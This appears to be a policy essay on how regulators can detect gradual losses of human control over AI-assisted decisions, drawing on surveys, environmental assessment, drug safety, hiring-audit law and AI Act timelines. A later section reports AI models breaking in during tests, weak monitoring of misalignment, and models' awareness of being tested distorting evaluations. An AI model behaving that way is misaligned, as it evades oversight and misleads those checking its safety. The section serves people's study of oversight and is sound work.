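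According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a 2021 survey of COVID-19 vaccination in India with about 25,000 respondents overstated vaccination with an average error of 37%, while a designed survey of about 2,700 people had an average error of 14%. Like the larger survey, the yearly return proposed for users of the NIST framework would cover an unrepresentative group, because only organisations that wanted the legal benefit would file it.

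### Why peer review can hide a shared decline

Peer review can miss a decline that all the local units share. Each unit's result in a given year has two parts:

unit's level = common level + unit's own deviation

Subtracting the average of all the units removes the common level:

unit's level − average level = unit's own deviation − average deviation

Suppose people really make 90% of the decisions in one council, 80% in another and 70% in a third, and ten years later each figure has fallen by 10 points. The first council is still 10 points above the average, the second is still at the average, and the third is still 10 points below it. The third council may learn something useful from the first, but ranking the councils against each other would not show that all three had declined.

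The EU uses a comparison of this kind in its yearly Joint Employment Report. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Joint Employment Report* (2025), officials take a country's level on each indicator, subtract the average of all member states, and divide by the standard deviation. They do the same with the country's change since the previous year. They then use the two scores to place the country in one of seven categories. If unemployment rose by two percentage points in every country, all these scores would stay the same.

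The employment gap between people with and without disabilities is a real example. Between 2023 and 2024, it widened in 15 of the 26 countries with figures for both years, and the unweighted average rose from 25.1 to 27 points. Because the average had risen, a country's change counted as neutral even if its gap widened by up to 4.2 points. These rules classed France as "better than average", although its gap had grown from 19.9 to 22.4 points.

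The Commission has added a check on whether a country's own figure got worse, but the check affects only countries whose change was already much worse than average. Changes shared across countries are still easy to find, because the annexes also include the raw figures and, for many indicators, the number of countries that improved or deteriorated. An AI regime should also publish raw figures and counts of this kind.

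Comparing each unit with its own result in a fixed year reveals the common trend. With the first year as the baseline, all three councils' scores fall by 10 points. Any error in the baseline will affect every later comparison, so the baseline year should have a larger sample and more careful checking than an ordinary year. The regime can still use the ranking to decide whose methods to copy.

### What the reports leave out

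Local reports would miss some losses even if they were accurate and compared with a fixed year. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* quotes Herbert Simon's point that it is not easy to infer the properties of a complex system from its parts and the laws of their interaction.

Competition can shift work to more automated units, which lowers the overall share of decisions made by people even if no unit changes how it works. Suppose two banks each handle 500 loan applications, and people decide 80% of them at one bank and 20% at the other, or half overall. The more automated bank is cheaper, so it grows to 800 applications while its rival shrinks to 200. People now decide only 32% of all applications, but each bank truthfully reports that the share its people decide is unchanged, and the simple average of the two reports is still 50%. Somebody has to weight each report by the number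 of decisions to see the loss.

Some units stop reporting because they have closed. If 100 of the 400 units close and an automated national website takes over their work, the other 300 may still report a human share of 80%. But the human share of all the work has fallen to 60%, assuming each unit did the same amount. To detect this drop, a statistician would have to track the work rather than the offices. Activities that never start are even harder to count, such as a training post that a firm doesn't create because AI can do a beginner's tasks.

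Many units may also depend on the same few models. *Lessons from complexity theory* warns that failures from a shared model may be correlated. Imagine that each of 400 councils has a 1% chance each year of losing its AI system for a month. The expected number of losses is four a year, whether the councils use 400 different systems or share one. With separate systems that fail independently, a few councils will probably lose theirs each year, and their neighbours can help. With a shared system, there is a 1% chance each year that all 400 will lose it at once, when no neighbour could spare staff. Drills could therefore overstate how well councils would cope, since each council might plan to borrow staff from next door. Each council can name its own supplier, but only someone who sees every council's answer can tell that they all depend on the same one.

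Finally, people may get used to having less influence. Suppose caseworkers judge their influence by what was normal five years earlier. If it falls by a point a year, they'll never notice a loss of more than 5 points, even after 20 years, when the true loss is 20. Officials could guard against this by storing real cases from 2026, with the names removed, and asking staff to decide them again in 2036. Officials could then compare what staff noticed and felt entitled to change in each year.

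### Asking people directly

Britain's Skills and Employment Survey has found a slow loss of influence at work, mostly before AI could have caused it. The survey asks people how much say they have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them and to what standard. The share of employees with a great deal of influence fell from 62% in 1992 to 44% in 2012 and 34% in 2024, according to WISERD's *Who’s thriving, who’s struggling and who’s stuck at the kitchen table*. That is a fall of nearly 0.9 percentage points a year, close to the rate in the worked example.

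The survey detected the fall in influence with modest samples of 3,200 people in 2012 and 2,824 in 2024 (Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, *What is Happening to Participation at Work*). The margin of error on the ten-point fall between those years is about 2.5 points, or somewhat more after allowing for the survey's weighting. One weakness is that only 32% of the people selected in 2024 took part. Influence had hardly changed between 2001 and 2012, so officials who looked only at those years could have concluded that the problem was over.

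Employers' reports might have given the opposite impression. In 2024, 74% of employees said that management held meetings where they could express their views, the highest share in the series. But only 28% thought they had a significant say in decisions that affected their work, down from 2017. An employer who reported the number of consultation meetings would have been accurate but missed the loss of influence.

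A survey like this could track AI's effects if it started early enough. Eurofound's *A new world of work* offers a possible European baseline. In 2024, 16% of workers said a computer program allocated their tasks to at least some extent, and 17% said one monitored their performance. Those figures measure only the use of software, so the survey would also need questions about whether workers could challenge its decisions.

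The cost would be manageable. If about a third of people say they have "a great deal" of influence and that share falls by a percentage point a year, two random samples of 3,900 people, taken three years apart, would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Changing expectations could distort the answers, because someone who has never had much influence may describe a smaller amount as "a great deal". This is a reason to combine the survey with the stored cases.

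### The rule against splitting projects

EU environmental law has tried to deal with losses that build up through many small decisions. Since 1985, a directive has required member states to assess the environmental impact of certain projects before approving them. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a booklet of court rulings, explains that developers cannot avoid assessment by splitting a project into smaller ones. Member states also cannot exempt every project in a group if the projects, taken together, are likely to have significant effects.

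The same logic limits the thresholds governments can set. Austria required an assessment of most airport extensions only if they would add at least 20,000 aircraft movements a year. In a case about Salzburg airport, the Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that this threshold was too high, because changes to small and medium-sized airports would never reach it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2024) states that a threshold may exempt an entire class of projects only if all of them, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects.

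A similar rule would be useful for AI. Suppose a council buys software to sort letters from residents, then a tool to draft replies, and then one to close simple cases. Each purchase might pass an assessment on its own, even though after the third, nobody at the council reads most of the letters.

The rule has been hard to apply in practice. *Same Space, Different Standards* (Hague et al., 2022) reviewed 93 assessments of cumulative effects on whales, dolphins, porpoises and seals in UK waters between 2009 and 2019, and scored 75% of them as weak or very weak. About half (49%) did not consider the project's effects in combination with other activities, which is the main purpose of such an assessment, and 63% did not state what period they covered. Some discussed how different pressures might interact, but none formally assessed those interactions.

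Quality depended heavily on the industry. Assessments for large offshore wind farms had an average of 24 pages on cumulative effects, while those for fish farms averaged a sixth of a page. Smaller projects may reasonably need less detail, and a low score doesn't prove that an animal came to harm. But cumulative effects are easy to miss when there are many small projects, and some projects are too small to need any assessment. Scores improved in five industries, including wind, wave and tidal energy. Hague and colleagues suggest that this was partly because renewable energy companies had worked together on guidelines.

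The problem extends beyond British waters. IAIA's *Trends, Issues, & Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (2019), a review of a decade of research, found that concepts, guidance and methods remained weak in many regions. Tejeda González, MacLean and colleagues compared eight countries and found gaps between what experts expect and what regulators require.

Courts don't always fill these gaps. In *Environmental impact assessment recent caselaw on the project and cumulative assessment*, Collar and Sismey-Durrant describe a British ruling that allowed each scheme's emissions to be judged separately against the national carbon budget. Almost any single scheme will look negligible by that standard. They also note that British courts rarely find that a developer has split a project to avoid assessment.

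Sabel and Zeitlin treat the directive as an example of experimentalist governance because the Commission must report on it every five years and has used the findings to revise it. They cite Andrea Lenschow's description of it as one of the worst-implemented EU environmental laws, but side with Joanne Scott and Jane Holder, who see signs that assessments have steered decisions away from some harmful projects. Both views may be right, since an assessment can improve a single project without tracking the combined effect of many projects.

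Leaving each AI deployer to assess cumulative effects would therefore be a mistake. A council can list its own three tools, but it can't be expected to know what every other council, landlord and employer in the region is using. A regional or sectoral body could assess the combined effect and give deployers a common method. It would also need to keep old assessments available. Hague and colleagues had trouble finding some assessments because official websites remove documents, in one case five years after the decision.

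### A painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks

Drug regulators also have to recognise a widespread harm from scattered local evidence. They rely mainly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, which works best when a reaction is rare and striking. This reporting system failed with rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999 that raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people taking it were old enough for a heart attack to seem unremarkable. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues point out in *The Tell-Tale Heart* (2007) that a doctor was very unlikely to connect one with the drug.

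Regulators did receive an early warning from a clinical trial. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, the trial, submitted in June 2000, found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, another painkiller. The initial interpretation was that naproxen protected the heart. Like a ranking of councils, the comparison was relative, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it. Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

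Pooled medical records could probably have revealed rofecoxib's danger sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used British general practitioners' records to study 3,218 rofecoxib users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They could detect the risk within two years of the drug's launch by comparing each patient's use just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months. Detecting it by comparison with other users took three years.

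The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which drug and which harm to look for. The two-year estimate may also be too high. Prescriptions were rising quickly at first, so patients would have been more likely to be taking the drug in recent months than in earlier ones even if it had been harmless.

The closest example to a success is also retrospective. Brownstein and colleagues took monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals and used 1997 and 1998, before the drug's launch, as a fixed baseline. They then applied a cumulative sum chart, a factory quality control method that adds up small departures from the baseline. Suppose the chart ignores the first standard deviation of any excess and raises an alarm when the total passes 1.18. Three consecutive months at 1.4 standard deviations above normal would each add 0.4, bringing the total to 1.2 and triggering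 the alarm, although no single month would look alarming.

The Boston chart first crossed its threshold in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, when admissions were 9% above the expected level. A longer rise began that November, and admissions returned to normal about a month after the drug's withdrawal. To check whether the hospitals had changed which patients they admitted, Brownstein and colleagues looked at admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and influenza, and aortic aneurysms, none of which followed the same pattern. But a related drug, celecoxib, had launched a few months before rofecoxib, and a chart of admissions could not have separated the two drugs' effects at the time.

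Like doctors' reports of side effects, serious incident reports under the EU AI Act tend to miss changes in everyday events. To find such changes, a regulator needs routine figures from before the AI system arrived. It could also copy the Boston check by tracking similar work that AI has not yet taken over. If staff are getting worse at both kinds of work, the cause may be low pay or high turnover rather than AI.

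The alarm would have to run on figures pooled across units. Brownstein and colleagues set their chart to give one false alarm every 50 months on average. If 400 units each ran such a chart, they would produce about eight false alarms a month, and officials would soon stop investigating the alarms.

### Dividing the work

Local reports can find more than a sceptic might expect, provided that somebody pools the raw results. The losses they miss need other sources.

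| Loss | Can local reports find it? | What else it needs | Who should own it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in one unit miss more errors | Yes, against the unit's own baseline | Planted cases | The unit, with an outside auditor |
| All units decline together | Yes, if pooled against a fixed year | Random audits for shared errors | Statistics office |
| Work moves to automated firms, or human offices close | Only partly | National figures that follow the work | Statistics office |
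| Many units rely on the same model | No, though each can name its supplier | A central register and joint drills | AI regulator |
| Many small uses add up | Rarely | A regional or sectoral assessment | AI regulator, with sector regulators |
| People get used to less influence | No | A repeated survey and stored cases | Statistics office |

The national statistics office is best placed to run the overall measurement. *Slow data public health* distinguishes "designed" data, which researchers collect for a purpose through surveys or registries, from "organic" data, a by-product of other activity. AI logs are organic data, and they leave out everyone who doesn't use the system. A statistics office knows how to draw a proper sample, keep a question the same for 30 years and adjust when a business closes. It also has less reason than an AI regulator to want the results to look good. In the EU,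 Eurostat could keep the definitions comparable across countries, as it already does for many employment figures.

A statistics office cannot order anyone to change anything, however, and a regulator could easily read its figures without acting on them. The law should therefore name the office that publishes the yearly comparison with the fixed baseline, and require the AI regulator to respond to it publicly. If the share of decisions made by humans had fallen everywhere, the regulator would have to say which goal, measure or rule it was changing, even if every unit had kept its place in the ranking.

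## Keeping reports and peer review honest

Pooling 400 reports reduces random error, but it can't correct the bias that arises when local units have a reason to look better than they are. The city that uses AI to draft its housing support decisions could mislead its overseers in several ways, most of which don't require a false figure.

### Gaming, selective reporting and ritualism

Gaming means improving a measured figure without improving what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the caseworkers notice that the people in the auditor's fictional claims never have a phone number on file. They check those claims carefully and skim the rest. The share of planted errors they correct rises from 62% to 90%, and the city reports this truthfully. An overseer can recognise gaming by comparing the figure with a related one that staff weren't trying to improve. If caseworkers were also catching more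 errors in real claims, for instance, fewer claimants should win their appeals.

Selective reporting means leaving out bad results. The city might have six offices and exclude the two worst from its average because they were "changing computer systems" that year. A gap or a changed definition that coincides with poor performance is a sign of selective reporting, so the overseer needs a list of everything the city should have reported. Some omissions are innocent, as when an AI system drafts the report and leaves out a problem. EU water reports have the same kind of gap when the status of a lake or river is unknown, whatever the reason.

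Ritualism means carrying out the required procedure while forgetting or avoiding its purpose. For example, the city files a full and accurate report every year. Officials from another city visit, everyone agrees that caseworkers need better training, and the same recommendation appears the next year. An overseer can recognise ritualism when the same recommendations keep appearing and nobody can name a decision that the review changed.

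An auditor who checked only whether the figures were accurate would catch some selective reporting, but would probably miss measures that had been gamed and procedures that had become a formality.

### When concealment pays

A company that considered only its own finances would conceal a failure whenever

cost of disclosure > chance of detection × penalty for concealment

The cost of disclosing a failure includes repairs, lost customers and any punishment for the failure itself. Suppose a company faces a fine of €15 million under the AI Act and expects a 5% chance of detection. The expected penalty is €750,000, so the company would keep quiet about any failure that would cost more than that to disclose. Withdrawing hiring software from several hundred customers could easily cost more. In California, a large developer that violates its own safety framework faces a fine of up to $1 million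 per violation (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). With the same chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $50,000 per violation.

Real companies also worry about their reputations, and some employees will report a problem even if doing so harms their employer. But the formula helps explain why a larger fine may not work. If the company must pay €15 million for the failure whether it confesses or gets caught, confessing is never the cheaper choice, and doubling the fine makes confessing even less attractive. To encourage confession, the law has to punish concealment more heavily than the failure.

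The chance of detection also depends on how long the evidence lasts. If a hidden failure has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the expected penalty rises to €3.4 million. Requiring deployers to keep a random sample of their logs for five years, rather than the AI Act's usual six months, would make concealment riskier without raising fines. The sample would need good privacy protection.

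### Peer review in practice

The closest precedent is the review of employment programmes under the EU's Open Method of Coordination. Bernard Casey and Michael Gold studied the first rounds in *Peer review of labour market programmes in the European Union* (2005). They found that participants learned something, but that they were mostly a small circle of officials and specialists, and that the lessons rarely spread beyond them. A 2005 collection edited by Jonathan Zeitlin and Philippe Pochet is more favourable. Zeitlin concluded that the EU's method influenced national policy most strongly when groups within a country used it to push for changes they already wanted. He had a stake in this conclusion as a co-author of the theory of experimentalist governance, but the conclusion is modest, since it implies that pressure from other governments did fairly little by itself.

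The United Nations runs a similar exercise on human rights. Under its Universal Periodic Review, every member state reports on its record every few years, other governments question it and make recommendations, and the state announces which it accepts. In their edited volume *Human Rights and the Universal Periodic Review*, Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking (2014) credit the process with near-universal participation but warn of ritualism, because a government can accept recommendations in Geneva and do little about them at home. A count of accepted recommendations would therefore be a poor measure of success.

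Three UN treaties, on the rights of children, women and people with disabilities, add outside evidence to the government's account. As de Búrca explains in *Global Experimentalist Governance and Human Rights*, committees of elected experts receive information from campaign groups as well as from states, issue non-binding recommendations, and often follow up on them. She cites a growing body of research that links joining such treaties to better human rights practice, but only where the country has some political openness and an active civil society, and where both campaigners and officials engage regularly with the committees. This is a correlation, and countries that engage seriously may have been improving anyway. Still, de Búrca and Zeitlin both find that review works best where people inside the country make use of it.

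*Regulating Aged Care* (John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) examines ordinary inspection of care homes in the United States, England and Australia, based on many years of observation and interviews. It describes homes that kept their paperwork in order for the inspectors without improving residents' lives. It also reports that Australian inspectors, who used 31 broad standards, gave more consistent ratings than American inspectors, who had more than 500 specific rules. An inspector can't check 500 rules properly in one visit, so different inspectors looked for different things.

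Inspection did change conduct in some of the Australian homes. Homes whose inspectors praised improvements complied better at the next inspection, even after the researchers allowed for earlier compliance. An AI regulator could apply both findings. It could use a few broad outcomes, because a 500-item checklist would probably lead employers to produce a document for each item. It could also talk to the staff who work with the system and recognise progress as well as faults.

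### New York City's hiring audits

Most reports never appeared under one existing AI law, New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let auditors largely decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, and only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

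In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting missing documents. An outsider couldn't tell whether an employer with no published audit had broken the law, didn't use such a tool, or had decided that its tool was exempt because a recruiter made the final decision.

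Officials have since found that the city couldn't tell either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. If all 17 were real, the department detected about 6% of violations, close to the 5% in the example above, even among companies whose compliance somebody had checked.

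The department relied heavily on complaints, but job applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists other weaknesses the auditors found, including inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate checks of the bias audits. The department promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations.

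The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August that another state audit had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest yearly list had a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies had become more honest or that they were using more AI, and the list alone doesn't show which.

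Requiring a nil return would remove much of this ambiguity. Every employer above a certain size would state each year whether it used a hiring tool and the grounds for any exemption it claimed. Most could do this in a few minutes. Failing to file would then be a violation, which an official could find by checking a list, and an auditor could test a random sample of the employers that answered "no".

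### Grading developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most advanced models publish more about themselves than most employers do, so outsiders can at least compare their promises. Stelling and colleagues, working with the organisation SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to judge how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

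Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is measured against much older ones. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found at any of the 12 companies. This figure is the most useful one for peer review, because a company can't easily call a practice unrealistic when a competitor has already committed to it.

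| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risk decisions | 20% | 75% |

Most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The first gap is serious for anyone concerned about human influence, because a slow social change is unlikely to be on a company's list of known dangers.

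The grades apply to documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may not do what it has written. They also caution that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could raise its grade just by adding sentences to its framework. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Experimentalist governance depends on outsiders being able to tell a sensible revision from an unjustified weakening, which is hard to do without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

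### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Checking a company's account of itself requires access to more than its published documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has done such checks most extensively with Anthropic, which publishes regular reports on the risks from its own models. These reports do include bad news. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for 11 months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

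In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

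The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. A pass or fail grade would have hidden this difference, which matters because an argument based on limited capabilities will no longer hold as models improve. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it did neither.

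There is some evidence that these reviews change what Anthropic publishes, though a report is easier to revise than a safeguard. Anthropic and METR both revised their texts during METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May, METR (2026) found that another report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and then updated its review, expecting changes to the public version.

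Preparing for an outside review can also uncover new facts. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and disclosed them in July 2026. In August, while collecting material that METR had requested, staff discovered relevant transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, as Anthropic recounts in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

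Since October 2026 Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that outsiders can examine evidence too sensitive to publish and then report their conclusions, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The first results show this arrangement's value and its main weakness. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. However, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers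 move faster.

That is a reasonable concern, but selective reporting can look much the same from outside. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private report, which gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that a figure above two was plausible. The public statement was defensible, but readers couldn't see how close the estimate was to two. METR could at least disclose that redactions had affected its evidence and describe in general terms what was missing. Any agreement with an outside reviewer should include the right to do this.

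One reviewer in one company still falls far short of peer review. A better model may be METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer who has seen inside all four companies is more likely to notice when one leaves out a problem that the others report.

### Giving regulators the means to verify

METR's access depends on the companies' consent. The November 2026 open letter calls for the EU to verify what developers declare, such as computing power and test results. Uuk reports that members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the organisations behind the letter. The AI Office could start by repeating a random sample of each developer's tests and comparing declared computing power with data centre records. It would need more technical staff and secure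 facilities to do so.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a problem that extra staff wouldn't solve. Companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the tests. In its March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) worried that a model's awareness of being tested weakens the results. The model's behaviour may then distort the measure even if its developer is completely honest.

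Claims about human influence may be easier to check. For example, an auditor can test the claim that staff corrected 62% of planted errors by repeating the exercise with new errors. Regulators can verify claims like this without waiting for a science of AI control.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or hidden measures | Gaming | Harder to compare one year with another |
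| Random audits | Selective reporting | Skilled auditors and staff time |
| Protected disclosure | Selective reporting | Some failures go unpunished |
| Rewards for reporting failures | Selective reporting | Trivial or invented reports |
| Reviewers from outside the industry | Ritualism and mutual politeness | Less knowledge of the work |
| Publishing what changed after each review | Ritualism | Cosmetic changes |

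Rotating the measures makes it harder to prepare for them, but rotating all of them would remove the fixed baseline needed to detect a slow decline. The city could keep its four main measures for decades and change only how it tests them. Its auditor could write hundreds of fictional claims, give the claimants phone numbers, plant a different random selection each year, and then publish the used ones so that staff could learn from them.

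More random audits raise the chance of detecting concealment. If an audit always uncovers it, increasing the number of audits from 20 to 80 of 400 local units each year raises a unit's chance of being caught from 5% to 20%. With a €15 million penalty, a company would have reason to disclose failures costing up to €3 million, instead of up to €750,000. At an assumed €30,000 per audit, the extra 60 audits would cost €1.8 million a year. Real audits will miss things, so the benefit would be smaller, but the audits would also improve the national estimate.

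Protected disclosure makes it safer for local units to admit failures. It should apply only to failures that a unit reports before it learns of an audit, and only if the unit then helps to correct them. A claimant who wrongly lost housing support should still be able to sue. Even with these limits, some careless organisations will escape fines they deserve. That seems acceptable when the failure would otherwise go unreported, but it would be hard to defend for deliberate harm.

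Rewards can encourage disclosure when protection alone is not enough. If disclosure would cost a company €900,000 and the expected penalty for concealment is €750,000, a reward of more than €150,000 would make disclosure cheaper than concealment. But paying for every report would encourage people to file trivial ones, or to let a small fault develop into one worth reporting. A regulator could reward a report only after another local unit has used it to find or prevent the same problem. Public recognition may be enough for some organisations, as praise was for some Australian care homes.

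Outside reviewers have less reason than competitors to be polite, and they may question habits that everyone in the industry shares. But they can also miss what an experienced caseworker would notice quickly. A panel made up of a caseworker from another city, a claimants' adviser and an auditor who has never worked in welfare would miss less than any one of them alone. The city shouldn't choose the panel's members, and they should declare who pays them.

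Publishing what changed after each review is the cheapest remedy for ritualism and the most direct test for it. The city would list every recommendation, including those it rejected, and explain how it responded and why. It could still report superficial changes, such as new posters and renamed committees, so the next year's reviewers should begin by checking whether last year's changes made any difference to claimants. If reviewers make the same recommendation a third time, the cause probably lies outside the office, and the regulator should raise it with whoever controls the budget or the rule.

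## Timing revision against the pace of deployment

An honest report that leads to a new rule is of little use if the rule arrives after people have lost the ability to act on it. Revision lag is the time from a change in the world to the application of a rule that responds to it:

revision lag = waiting for the next report + compiling + reviewing + deciding + applying

Suppose employers report on their use of AI once a year, and between reports they start letting AI reject job applicants without anyone reading the applications. On average, such a change happens halfway between two reports, so the first wait, until the next report, is half a year. (Under the six-year water cycle it would be three years.) The table compares a law with a code of practice that officials can revise themselves. All the durations are assumptions.

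| Step | Law | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next report | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Compiling | 0.5 years | 0.25 years |
| Reviewing | 0.5 years | 0.25 years |
| Deciding | 2 years | 0.25 years |
| Applying | 1 year | 0.25 years |
| Revision lag | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Growth of a use that doubles yearly | about 23-fold | about 2.8-fold |

The last row comes from a simple formula:

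growth during the lag = 2^(revision lag ÷ doubling time)

If AI rejected 10,000 applicants a month in this way at the start, it would be rejecting about 226,000 a month by the time the law applied, and about 28,000 by the time the code did. The gap is smaller when growth is slower, but a use that grows by 50% a year would still grow about sixfold before the law applied and less than twofold before the code did.

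More frequent reporting would help the law only a little, because deciding on a revision and applying it take three of the 4.5 years. Quarterly reports would cut the average wait for a report to about six weeks, but the use would still grow 17-fold before the revision took effect. Halving the time the legislature takes would reduce that growth to 11-fold, even with yearly reports.

### The condition a regime has to meet

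A long lag does no lasting harm if people can still undo the change at the end of it. The condition that matters is therefore:

detection time + revision lag < time until the change is hard to reverse

Detection time is how long a change takes to stand out from random variation. For the 400 reports with slightly correlated errors, it took 4.5 years to reach an 80% chance of noticing the decline. If a law then took another 4.5 years, the response would come nine years after the decline began.

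The city that decides housing claims has much less time. Two of its 12 caseworkers retire each year, so its capacity without AI falls below the agreed minimum in the third year. If a new caseworker needs a year's training, a rule requiring the city to train replacements has to apply within two years. Detecting the decline takes almost no time, since anyone can count the caseworkers. The code would arrive soon enough, but by the time the law applied, the city would have only four caseworkers left. They could decide 160 claims a week and would have little time to teach anyone.

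A designer can also change the right-hand side of the condition. If the city replaced one of the two caseworkers who retire each year, its capacity would stay above the minimum until the fifth year. Paying for one trainee a year may be easier than getting a legislature to act faster.

### How long the AI Act has taken

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to Marcelin's timeline for the European Parliament, the Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models. They were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The first duties therefore began about two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.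 The timing was lucky, because the law was already open for amendment when the technology changed.

The rules for high-risk systems have taken longer. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the technical standards. Marcelin reports that the two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

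In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to postpone the high-risk duties and simplify parts of the Act. Negotiators had hoped to agree on it by late April 2026 but disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

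The start date for duties on AI in listed fields such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. A use of AI that doubles every year will grow about 2.5-fold during the 16-month delay for listed fields.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if a provider lawfully sells even one copy of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Hiring software launched in the autumn of 2027 will now qualify. Developers update AI software often, so many may lose the exemption quickly, but that depends on which changes regulators count as significant. For such systems used by public authorities, providers and deployers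 have until August 2030 to comply. A city that bought its benefits software in 2027 might not have to follow the rules until nine years after the Commission proposed them.

### Reviews that come before the experience

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review the Act on a fixed timetable. Every year, the Commission must check whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. It must also carry out larger evaluations at longer intervals. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 18 evaluation tasks between 2025 and 2031.

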